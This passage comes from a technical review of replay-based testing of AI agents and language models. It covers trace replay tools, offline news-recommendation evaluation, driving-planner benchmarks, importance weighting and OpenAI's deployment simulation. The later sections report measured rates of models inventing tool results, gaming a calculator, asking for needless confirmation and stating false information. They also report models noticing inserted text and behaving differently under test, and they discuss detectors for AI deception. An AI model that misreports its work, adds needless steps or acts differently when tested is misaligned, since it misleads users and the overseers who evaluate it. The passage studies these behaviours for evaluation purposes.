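Changes elsewhere in the agent can also make an old trace unsuitable. Chronicle detects some of these by counting how many times the program reaches a recorded boundary. Each time, the program receives the next stored output. If it reaches the boundary more or less often than in the trace, for example because a developer removed a retry, the replay stops with an error and the team knows to record the incident again.

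The count doesn't detect a change in order. Suppose the refund agent used to check the customer's identity before paying, and a code change reverses the two steps. If both come from the trace, each still occurs once, so the replay continues. Chawla and Koul say that a fingerprint of the order of steps would solve this with little overhead, but the version they tested lacks one. The count also doesn't show whether a step received the same input. If new code leaves the refund limit out of the prompt, the model step can still return the reply recorded when the limit was there.

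Counting can also make a replay fail when the repair is correct. If a developer puts the trade guard before the order tool in the code, the agent never reaches the tool, and a replay that requires a recorded order step would stop with an error.

NovaFabric, a recorder for agent runs, has stricter checks. In its current version, a replay stops if the program makes a call with no recorded answer or leaves a recorded answer unused (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026, *NovaFabric*). A permissive setting lets the replay continue and logs the difference.

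An earlier version of Chronicle took the model's answers from the record but sent tool calls to the real network. Its reports still counted those calls as replayed, which made the replays appear more complete than they were. In an evaluation published in September, Seyedkazemi Ardebili replayed ten recorded scenarios with this version. None made a live model call, but only two finished within five minutes. The other eight got stuck on the network calls. The current version can also replay many tool answers, but he has not yet repeated the evaluation with it.

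### State that the trace leaves out

Tools often use a clock, a database or random numbers as well as their recorded input, so running them live can change the result. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) re-executed the recorded commands of 111 coding-agent runs, and 80 of the runs gave exactly the same results. Most of the mismatches came from commands that printed random codes or listed items in no fixed order.

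In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the code from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They did this twice under each of two settings. They seeded the random number generator once at the start in the first setting, and also reseeded it before every step in the second. The number of runs that counted as reproduced depended on the setting and on what they compared.

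| What had to match | Generator set once | Generator reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

With the generator set once, 25 runs failed the strictest comparison because the text about when a login token expired differed. Nearly all still ended with the right database and verdict. Four other runs printed the right text but left different data in the database. A team that compared only printed text would have rejected many usable replays and accepted four with the wrong data.

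A replay that passes all these checks can still behave differently afterwards. One run with 20 logins passed the strictest comparison under both settings. Liu and Lu then added code that logged out with the latest login token and used the first token to change a playlist. The change worked with the generator set once, but failed with the generator reset before every step, because the logins had produced the same token and logging out had cancelled it. Cut-point replay has the same weakness. If a live tool needs something that the earlier recorded steps would have set up, the tester has to restore it separately.

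### Recorded tests at Block, BMW and AWS

The payments company Block also tests its agent with recordings, in one of the four layers of tests described in its *Testing Pyramid for AI Agents*. The lowest layer uses invented model replies to check ordinary code, such as the limit on the number of turns. The second replays recorded model replies and recorded sessions with MCP tool servers. The third runs benchmarks several times with real models and measures success rates. The highest has a model grade answers three times and takes the majority vote.

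Block doesn't run live model tests when developers submit code, because they are too slow, expensive and unreliable. Its recorded tests are meant to check how the code handles a reasonable model reply, so Block accepts that they won't reflect later improvements in the model. They won't reflect a decline either. Block also writes that these tests verify whether the agent uses the right tools in the right order. But the recorded replies already set that order, so the tests can only show that the code still carries it out.

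Block's software finds a recorded reply by a fingerprint of the input messages, so a changed message no longer matches the recording. This is safer than counting, but the fingerprint may not cover everything the model receives. Block's sample code keeps the system prompt and tool definitions separate from the messages. If the fingerprint covers only the messages, a developer could rewrite the system prompt and still get the old reply.

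Block describes its approach to tool servers as recording once and replaying "forever". This works for testing how the code handles old answers, but Liu, Hu and colleagues found that tools change often, so the recordings will gradually stop resembling what the agent receives in use.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes similar tests at BMW and Amazon Web Services (AWS). In one test, of an agent that helps drivers, scripted model replies take the conversation through a greeting and a check of the vehicle. The customer then asks for winter tyres, a real model takes over, and the test checks whether it books an appointment with the right details. This tests the current model only from that point in the conversation, and the model could pass once by luck.

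Their other case is an agent that investigates faults in cloud services. One test checks that the agent looks at the system's architecture before the error logs, because several services produce similar errors. Another gives it made-up tool responses that point to a known fault, such as a deleted network rule, so the team doesn't have to break a real system. Kohl and colleagues warn that if developers replace every component with a stand-in, the test no longer shows whether the components work together.

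They report faster debugging and easier testing, but give no measurements. The tests for the driver agent covered 96% of its code, but a test can run a guard and still miss a change in its threshold, as the surviving mutants in Chronicle show.

### What a frozen model leaves untested

A cut-point test with a recorded model reply can show that the code blocks a particular mistake. It can't show how often the current model makes that mistake. Let $m$ be the share of requests for which the model sends a bad order, and $g$ the share of those orders that the code lets through. The share of requests that end in a bad trade is then

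$$m \times g.$$

The recorded incident provides evidence about $g$ for only one order. Suppose the guard lets through 10% of bad orders. If a new model sends bad orders for 10% of requests instead of 2%, bad trades rise from 0.2% to 1% of requests. The cut-point test gives the same result in both cases.

A new model can also change $g$ by making different mistakes. For example, it might split the sale of 1,000 shares into 40 orders of 25 shares, each worth 4,750 dollars. A guard with a limit of 5,000 dollars per order would let all of them through.

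The old recording remains useful after the upgrade. If the tool still accepts the same kind of order, the test shows that the guard would block the recorded mistake whichever model made it. But if the developer tried to prevent the mistake by rewriting the prompt, a test that keeps the recorded order can't show whether the rewrite worked.

Running the current model live after the cut gives some evidence about its behaviour, but the result varies by chance. To account for this, *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) restores a failed run to the state before a chosen step, replaces the agent's action and lets the same agent continue five times. It then does the same with the original action as a control. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the new action and one of five with the old one, the replacement gets credit for 60 percentage points instead of 80.

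### Recorded tool answers for a new model

Another way to test a new model is to give it the tool results recorded in a trace and let it make its own decisions. Vispute and Kadam (2026) call this "mock replay" in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*. Their example is an agent at Oracle that investigated a database connection failure. It checked the network names, found that one of three machines had stopped accepting connections, and traced this to a lack of memory. They propose comparing a newer model's conclusions with the original agent's at each step and at the end. They plan to test a changed prompt this way on 50 incidents, but report no results yet.

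Chronicle also gives no rule for handling requests that aren't in the trace. Suppose the new model requests the amount of free disk space on the failed machine, which the old agent never checked. The tester could handle this request in several ways, each of which can distort the result.

| Response to the request | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| Stop with an error | A sensible question counts as a failure. |
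| Return the next recorded answer | The model asks about disk space and receives a list of machines that accept connections. |
| Return the most similar recorded answer | The model receives figures for a different machine and draws the wrong conclusion. |
| Ask the live system | Someone has since repaired the machine, so the fault is gone. |

Returning the next recorded answer also makes the new model look more like the old one than it is. Whatever queries the new model sends, it receives the evidence that led the old agent to its diagnosis, so it is more likely to reach the same conclusion.

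Such requests are common, even without a change of model. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 data-processing problems. The model made the same decision all three times on 84% of the problems, but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%. In one case, all three runs decided to quarantine a record with a negative price, but only one called the tool that alerts a person. A test that compared only final decisions would have missed this difference. Khatchadourian concludes that a fixed list of responses isn't enough if the agent makes different calls, and that testers need an explicit rule for calls that don't match the recording.

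In *CacheRL*, Islam, Thakur and colleagues (2026) measured how often stored answers fit a model's tool calls. They trained a small model to use tools, with 40,850 stored results instead of live services. About 50% of its calls matched a stored call exactly. For another 17%, the software returned the answer to a similar call, and for the remaining 33% it returned any answer from the same tool. In one example, the model asked for the weather in San Francisco and received the weather in San Jose. It processed the result correctly, but its answer was wrong for San Francisco. The stored results and the training tasks came from the same collection, so a new model on new tasks might find even fewer matches.

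A miss can come from a gap in the index of stored results, even when the model did nothing new. At first, only 1% of calls matched exactly, because many stored results were missing from the index. Islam and colleagues also gave the final answer less weight in scoring when the tool results were poor matches. Testers could similarly give separate results for runs with only exact matches, although those runs may be easier.

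Some testers have a model invent the missing answers, as in *StableToolBench*. *GroupTravelBench* keeps these invented answers out of its main store and logs the requests so that researchers can get real answers later. Getting the real answer later works for a hotel's address, but not for the free disk space on a machine during last month's failure.

A working copy of the whole environment can return results for requests that the agent didn't make in the original run. Canale and Soulis' agents work in a simulated shop with customers, orders and stock. The software can restore the shop to its state before any step, and it checks that every recorded action still gives exactly the same result. If the agent then looks up a different order, it gets that order's real entry. The refund agent's developers could keep a dated copy of their order database, but they would still need a stand-in for the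 outside payment service.

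## Logs of one system used to judge another: news recommendation, driving and language models

A developer can restore an old order database but can't bring back last month's customers to talk to a new agent. If the old agent offered a customer a refund, the log contains the customer's reply to that offer, but not how they would have replied to an offer of a replacement item. News websites had this problem long before chatbots did, because they could only record whether a visitor clicked on the article displayed, not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one.

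### Yahoo's replay method

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, tested new recommendation rules on logs from Yahoo's front page. For some visitors, Yahoo had chosen the featured article at random from those available. The replay method runs the new rule on these visits in order, using each visitor's details. The tester keeps only the visits where the rule picks the article that the visitor actually saw. The estimated click rate is the share of kept visits with a click.

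With $K$ articles to choose from, the random choice matches the rule's choice with probability $1/K$, whoever the visitor is and whichever article the rule picks. About one event in $K$ is therefore kept, and collecting $T$ of them takes $KT$ logged events on average. Because chance alone decides which events are kept, they are a fair sample of what would have happened if the new rule had chosen the articles. Li and colleagues prove that every possible sequence of kept events has the same probability in the replay as on live traffic, so the method also works for rules that learn from earlier clicks. The proof assumes that visits are independent and that visitors' tastes don't change.

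The method fails if the old system chose articles to suit its visitors. Suppose half of 2,000 visitors are football fans. A football article gets clicks from 10% of fans and 2% of the others, so a rule that shows it to everyone would have a click rate of 6%. But the old system showed it to 90% of fans and 10% of the others. The replay keeps 900 visits by fans, with 90 clicks, and 100 visits by others, with two clicks. The estimate is 9.2%, because the old system showed the article mostly to the people most likely to click.

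A tester who knows the old system's probabilities can correct this by dividing each click by the probability that the visitor would see the article:

$$\frac{90/0.9 + 2/0.1}{2{,}000} = \frac{120}{2{,}000} = 6\%.$$

Li and colleagues mention another solution, discarding some of the over-represented events at random, but this wastes more data. Neither method works if the old system showed the article only to fans, because the log has no information about how other readers would respond.

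### The test on real traffic

Li and colleagues collected about 40 million events with randomly chosen articles in the first ten days of November 2009. About 20 articles were available at any time, so a replay would keep around two million events. During the same days, an existing algorithm chose the articles for a separate group of visitors. They replayed that algorithm's choices on the random log, and the estimated click rates were very close to the real ones, both for individual articles and for each day's total.

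The researchers made one adjustment, counting consecutive views of an article by one visitor as a single view. The algorithm often showed a visitor the same article several times in a row, and people are probably less likely to click on something they have already ignored.

They also tested three algorithms that learn from clicks. Yahoo's business rules sometimes forced an article onto the page, and the logs didn't record when. The researchers therefore divided each algorithm's replayed click rate by its live click rate and checked whether this ratio was similar for different algorithms on the same day. For the two simpler algorithms, the ratios rose and fell together over 16 days, with a slope of 1.02. For the simplest and the most complex, the slope over 18 days was 1.11. If the ratios are roughly proportional, the replay overstated one algorithm's click rate relative to the other's by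 about 11%, so a smaller difference between them in a replay might not be real.

*Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) points out that discarding events also speeds up time for the algorithm being tested. A news story stays active for between a few hours and two days, and its click rate falls as it ages. With 20 articles, a learning algorithm sees only a twentieth of the visits it would see on the real site before a story disappears. The paper suggests this is why an algorithm that ignored visitors' details won a contest scored by replay on Yahoo's data.

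### Weights for longer sequences

The news page makes one choice per visit, whereas an agent makes a series of choices. For a whole trace, the tester multiplies the corrections for each step. Let $\pi_0(a_t \mid h_t)$ be the probability that the old system takes the recorded action $a_t$ after the history $h_t$ (everything in the trace up to that point), and let $\pi'(a_t \mid h_t)$ be the same probability for the candidate. The *importance weight* of a trace with $T$ steps is

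$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi'(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

Suppose the old refund agent took its three recorded steps with probabilities 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, and the candidate would take them with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. This trace's weight is $1.5 \times 0.75 \times 1 = 1.125$, so it counts for slightly more than average. To estimate the candidate's success rate, the tester multiplies each trace's result (1 for success, 0 for failure) by its weight and averages the products.

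The formula leaves out the customers' replies and the tools' outputs because, given the same history, their probabilities are the same for both systems and cancel out. If the tools or customers have changed since the recording, these probabilities no longer cancel, and the estimate may be wrong.

Weights also make the estimate less precise, because a few traces with large weights can dominate it. The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of equally weighted traces that would give the same precision:

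$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\text{mean of } w^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of traces and the weights average 1. Suppose the mean squared ratio is 1.1 at every step, whatever happened before. This is a modest difference between two agents. It would arise if the old one chose equally often between two tools and the candidate chose one of them 66% of the time. The mean squared weight of a whole trace is then $1.1^T$. After 10 steps, 1,000 traces are worth about 386. After 30 steps they are worth about 57, and after 100 steps about 0.07, which is less than a single run of the candidate. The decline is exponential, like that of the share of runs still on the recorded path ($p^T$).

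An effective sample size computed from the weights of the logged traces can't be less than one, so for long traces it can be much too high. The log is probably missing the rare traces that would have enormous weights.

The old system must also have taken, at least some of the time, each action that the candidate would take in the same situation. An agent recorded at temperature zero rarely meets this condition, because it nearly always takes its most probable action. The tester also needs accurate probabilities for both systems, correct grades for the recorded runs, and requests like those the candidate will receive.

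These conditions are easier to meet when there are few options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applied weights to the logs of a health coach, but only to its choice of tool and conversational style at each turn. The researchers capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. But they had to estimate the old system's probabilities, and their estimates for the choice of tool were off by about 16 percentage points on average. They made no claim about the value of whole conversations.

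### Driving with and without feedback

Many tests leave out the weights and only check how closely a new system's choices match the recorded ones. This can be badly misleading for self-driving cars, because each movement of the car changes the situation it faces next.

*NuPlan* (2021), a benchmark built from recorded human driving, distinguishes two kinds of test. In an *open-loop* test, the planning software proposes a path at each moment, and the tester compares it with the human driver's. The car follows the recorded path whatever the software proposes. In a *closed-loop* test, the proposed path steers a simulated car. The other cars either repeat their recorded movements or react to the traffic around them.

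Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, scored planners both ways on 1,118 nuPlan scenes, using a scale from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, other cars replayed | Closed loop, other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, a simple set of rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PlanCNN, learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Urban Driver, learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
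| PDM-Open, learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed, improved rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, improved rules with a learned correction | 84 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score, although its only inputs were its own motion and the centre line of its route, so it had no information about other cars. IDM, which follows the centre line and keeps its distance from the car ahead, had the worst open-loop score but beat every purely learned planner in closed loop. When Dauner and colleagues lowered IDM's acceleration limit, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, but its closed-loop score with reacting cars fell from 77 to 54.

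In one scene, for example, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its open-loop score, but it stayed on the road throughout the simulation. PDM-Open chose the human's lane, but in closed loop its small errors built up until the car left the road. In open loop they couldn't build up, because the car returned to the human's path at every step. Prefix replay has the same weakness if the tester restores the recorded conversation before each turn, because the candidate's mistakes don't carry over into later turns.

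A planner's open-loop score can have little to do with how it drives. PDM-Hybrid's learned correction doubled its open-loop score, from 42 to 84, but the car drove exactly as before. The simulator's steering uses only the first two seconds of a planned path, and the correction changes only the part after that.

Closed-loop tests also have faults. Replayed cars can't brake for a car that wasn't in the recording, and if the simulated car drives faster than the human did, objects can suddenly appear in front of it. Dauner and colleagues found the reacting cars unrealistically passive. The human driver's recorded path, which scores 100 in open loop, scored 94 with replayed traffic and 80 with reacting traffic, perhaps partly because the other cars no longer moved as they had around the human.

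*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), from the benchmark's developers, reports the same pattern. Learned planners did well in open loop but poorly in closed loop, even with training methods meant to prevent this, and IDM had the best closed-loop scores. The paper cautions that the reacting cars used a similar model, which may have given IDM an unfair advantage. Newer learned planners may drive much better, but their open-loop scores would be poor evidence of that.

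### Why weights rarely work for language models

In principle, a tester could use importance weights to judge a new language model from an old model's responses. This requires *teacher forcing*, giving the new model the recorded response and reading the probability it assigns to each token. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) report in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer this for their chat models. Among companies that host open models, they found only one reliable service, from Fireworks AI.

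Long responses add to the problem because every token counts as a step. If the mean squared ratio were 1.01 per token, 1,000 logged responses of 500 tokens each would give an estimate about as precise as seven responses from the model being evaluated. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), a paper on training, describes a common shortcut that uses the ratio for a single token instead of the product of the ratios for all tokens. This avoids extreme weights but biases the result, and the bias grows as the two models diverge.

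The probability that an agent writes a particular text may also differ from the probability that it takes the action the text describes. The refund agent could ask for the same refund in many different wordings, and calculating the exact weight would require adding up the probabilities of all those wordings. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that tests which score only the logged action text use an approximation, and proposes a method that needs no weights.

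Landesberg and Narayan tested how well weights work in practice by using one Llama model's responses to 4,961 prompts to judge four other setups. For an identical model with a different random seed, every weight should have been 1, but the effective sample size was 26% of the full sample. Landesberg and Narayan suggest that differences in how the service splits text into tokens, or variation in the service itself, corrupted the probabilities. For a changed prompt, a larger model and a deliberately unhelpful model, the effective sample size was 0.4–0.7% of the full sample, or about 20 to 35 responses.

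The researchers then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size above 80%. But the estimates still ranked only 47% of pairs of models correctly, when guessing would get 50%. A high effective sample size means that no small group of responses dominates, but the log may still lack the kind of response the new model would write. For the three setups that differed from the original, only 19–49% of the logged responses were typical of the new model.

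Landesberg and Narayan got much better results with a simpler method. They had each model write new responses, scored them with a cheap grader, and used a small set of more reliable scores to correct the grader. This ranked 94% of pairs correctly, using GPT-5's scores as the reference. So when a tester can run the candidate, old responses are more useful for checking the grader than for estimating the candidate's quality.

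*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) also has the candidate write new responses, but uses old ones that people have already graded to correct an automatic grader. An old response gets more weight if its meaning is close to that of the candidate's responses, so the method needs no token probabilities. In the paper's experiments, it had smaller errors than the alternatives. But it depends on how the software measures similarity in meaning. Promises to refund $40 and $400 might count as very similar, although only one is correct.

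### Whether models recognise text they didn't write

Prefix replay needs no weights because the candidate model writes its own next response, but another model wrote the earlier ones. If the candidate detects this, it may behave differently than it would in a conversation where all the responses were its own.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models process their own text differently from text written by other models. They measured how uncertain each model was about the next token as it read its own and other models' responses to the same 20 prompts. All five models they compared were least uncertain when reading their own responses. The effect was almost absent in the smallest models and largest in those with about 70 billion parameters. A Llama model that had received only the initial training on general text didn't show it.

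That Llama model's chat version could also report inserted text when asked. In one test, the researchers asked it to think of a food and began its answer with "Haggis is". The model usually reported that someone had supplied the opening. It stopped doing so when they replaced its internal record of the question with that of a request to describe haggis. The model therefore seems to compare the text with what it had planned to write. G. and Lindsey warn that behaviour after inserted text differs from natural behaviour, which complicates tests that rely on inserting text. However, their models were well behind the best available, and the prompts were simple.

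Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more capable models. They asked the models about harmless preferences, such as whether they preferred independent or blockbuster games, and kept only questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the inserted text in 9–35% of cases, depending on where it was, and never denied writing its own text. With the most helpful instructions, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning.

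Models also departed from the inserted text without flagging it. When the text was an earlier turn, Opus 4.5 returned to its original preference in 28% of cases while still identifying the turn as its own. When the text was the start of its current answer, it more often did the opposite, and in 28% of cases it identified the text as foreign but followed it anyway.

It is hard to tell whether noticing inserted text causes a model to change its behaviour. Across models, detecting the text and changing course were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08). Models changed course far more often when the text contradicted their preference than when it supported it, so a stable preference may explain much of the change. Differences in style mainly affected whether the models flagged the text. A candidate model can therefore return to its usual behaviour during a replay even if it never mentions that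 the earlier turns look wrong.

Longer transcripts contain other clues about who wrote them. Wang and colleagues found that their testing software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that it hadn't written the messages, and removing the tags substantially changed how often it disowned the messages. Some models were also more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful runs, so a model's denial that it wrote something is weak evidence that it has recognised anything.

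In a more controlled test with 14 models, several could distinguish original turns from replaced ones when asked. But when the researchers just told the models to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement. A tester who looks only for such remarks will miss most of the problem. OpenAI has measured how much other models' turns distort replays of ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

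### Classifiers trained on another model's responses

Developers also use stored responses to train classifiers, for example to detect false statements. A classifier may then have to judge a model whose responses were not in the training data.

The resulting loss of accuracy varies widely. *When Detection Fails* (2025) trained classifiers to recognise social media posts written by fine-tuned language models. On posts from one small Llama model, a classifier trained on that model's own posts was right 86.4% of the time, and one trained on posts from a closely related model was right 78.2% of the time. Posts from models without the fine-tuning were almost useless as training data, giving accuracies of 50–56%. But *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) found only a slight loss when it tested detectors on text from a different model. The fine-tuned models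 in the first study imitated human posts closely, which may have left fewer clues common to all the models.

Lie detectors give similarly mixed results. Researchers usually score them by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random true statement, so 0.5 is chance. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* trained detectors on a Llama model's internal activity during simple, artificial examples of honesty and deception. The detectors scored 0.96 to 0.999 on more realistic cases of deception by the same model, even though these cases were quite unlike the training examples.

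Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested whether training on a model's own lies would make detectors more reliable. They pressured models into contradicting the models' own answers to neutral questions, then trained Gemma models to recognise the lies. The score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking a model without this training. Using a model's own responses therefore isn't enough if they don't cover the behaviour that matters. The labels were also uncertain, since a second check changed about a quarter of them.

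A correction for a grader can fail in the same way. Landesberg and Narayan fitted theirs to one model's responses and applied it to the four other setups. The corrected scores were still accurate on average for three of them, but were 0.31 too high, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the deliberately unhelpful model. They recommend collecting about 50 to 200 reliable scores for each new model before reusing an old correction. Their check compares only averages, so a grader that is too generous about refunds and too harsh about exchanges could still pass.

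## Recent ChatGPT conversations replayed with an unreleased model

Before releasing several recent models, OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations with them to forecast how often they would misbehave in real use. The company calls this form of prefix replay *deployment simulation*. After releasing a model, OpenAI can measure its real behaviour and compare it with the forecast.

Williams, Raymond and Carroll described an early version of this method in December 2025, in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, the early version could predict whether a behaviour was about to become much more common. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explained the method in full and tested it on three releases in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating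 Deployment* (June 2026).

### From an old conversation to a forecast

The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation off after the sampled message and have the unreleased model respond. Software then searches the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any it finds to a list of known ones. For each behaviour on the list, a grader labels the responses, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real responses.

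Suppose the grader flags 40 of 200,000 replayed responses, which gives a forecast of 20 per 100,000. If the rate in real use turns out to be 30 per 100,000, the forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a forecast $f$ and an observed rate $r$, Williams and colleagues define the error as

$$\max\left(\frac{f}{r}, \frac{r}{f}\right),$$

so a forecast of half the true rate is as bad as a forecast of twice the true rate.

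The replay stops after the candidate's response because the original user can't react to it. In early experiments, simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 each came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four are "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. The sample includes only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes business accounts, coding agents, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

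The researchers forecast the rates of 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as making up a tool's result or claiming to have finished a task. The researchers also used the same list for retrospective forecasts of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

### The direction of large changes

OpenAI's usual test of harmful content uses difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. A new model failing more of these prompts than its predecessor suggests that the behaviour will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared this test with the replay of recent conversations on nine types of harmful content over three releases. In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these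 13 cases, and the difficult prompts in seven. Across all 27 cases, the replay was correct in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

Among the large changes, the replay was wrong only about sexual content in GPT-5.2. It predicted a fall of about a third, but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 responses.

There were only thirteen cases. In five, the replay was right and the difficult prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. If each method were equally likely to be the one that was right, all five would favor the replay about 3% of the time. But three of the five cases concern extremism, where every model passed all the difficult prompts. The researchers counted these ties as wrong predictions, which is reasonable because a test that every model passes can't predict an increase. That leaves only two cases in which the difficult prompts predicted the wrong direction and the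 replay predicted the right one.

The researchers predict whether a rate will rise or fall by comparing a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, so errors that affect both replays largely cancel. For harassment in GPT-5.2, for example, the simulated rate fell from 34 to 29 per 100,000, while the real rate fell from 70 to 56. Both simulated rates were about half the real ones, but the replays correctly predicted the decrease.

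### Exact rates

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all three releases, and forecast and observed rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But a strong correlation is fairly easy to achieve, because a behaviour that is common in one model tends to be common in the next.

A harder test is whether the replay forecasts better than assuming that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that it would, publishing it before they looked at the results. The evidence didn't support it. The replay gave better forecasts for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse than reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The table shows the rates for six of the behaviours, in cases per 100,000 responses.

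| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting information as true despite contrary reasoning | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

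The replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results three times as often as its predecessor. For harassment and false information, however, the predecessor's rates were much closer to GPT-5.4's actual rates than the replay's forecasts were.

The preregistered score for a forecast share $p$ and an observed share $q$ was

$$-\left[\,q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\,\right],$$

where lower is better. It gives common behaviours more weight. The replay's large gain on tool results almost exactly cancelled its large loss on false information, and calculator hacking, a behaviour described below, accounts for most of the remaining gap. Without it, the two methods would have been almost level.

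The replay predicted the real rates more accurately than the old rates did for eight of the 11 behaviours whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues emphasise the large changes because they matter most for safety. But nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change, and choosing the ones that did guarantees that the old rates are wrong by a factor of at least 1.5.

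A developer could also combine the two methods by multiplying the old model's real rate by the change that the replay predicts. For hate, GPT-5.2's replayed rate on its own conversations was 14.3 and GPT-5.4's was 25.1, so the combined forecast would be

$$17.8 \times \frac{25.1}{14.3} \approx 31,$$

which is closer to the observed 39 than either the old rate or the raw forecast. For the nine types of harmful content in GPT-5.4, the average error (a geometric mean) would be a factor of about 1.4, compared with 1.5 for the replay alone and 1.6 for the old rates. Nine behaviours are too few to show that this would work for the next model, but it costs nothing extra if the developer has already replayed both models.

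### Revisions after the release

Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts in early March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, when the model had been in public use for over a month. They say nobody on the team looked at the relevant results until the next day. The hypotheses, the list of behaviours and the scoring rule stayed the same.

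After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes in the figures it was comparing the replay with, both of which had favoured the replay. One made the forecasts from difficult prompts look worse than they were. The other, a copying error, gave GPT-5.2's rate of false information as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

| Forecasts | Better than old rates | p-value | Better than difficult prompts | p-value |
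|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April, after release but before the team saw results | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, with both mistakes corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

A p-value is the probability of an average advantage at least this large if neither method were really better. The p-value for the final advantage over difficult prompts is just below the usual limit of 0.05, but the researchers say this shouldn't count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

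The April forecasts are a fair test of the improved method, since the team couldn't adjust them to fit the results. But only the March forecasts could have influenced the decision to release GPT-5.4, and they showed no clear advantage over either alternative. The improvements also didn't help with every behaviour. The figures OpenAI published with the model in March imply about 47 cases of harassment per 100,000 responses. The April forecast was 36.5, further from the observed 63.4, although OpenAI may have processed the two sets of data differently.

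OpenAI used the March figures mainly as a check for large regressions and said that a more serious deterioration would have led it to investigate further.

### Old conversations or an unrealistic replay

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the replay doesn't behave like ChatGPT. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.4, after its release, to replay its own conversations.

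| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations, against GPT-5.4 in real use | The replay environment |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 replayed on its own | The conversations |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 in real use | Both |

Let $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's conversations, and $r(5.4)$ its rate in real use. The total error is then the product of the other two:

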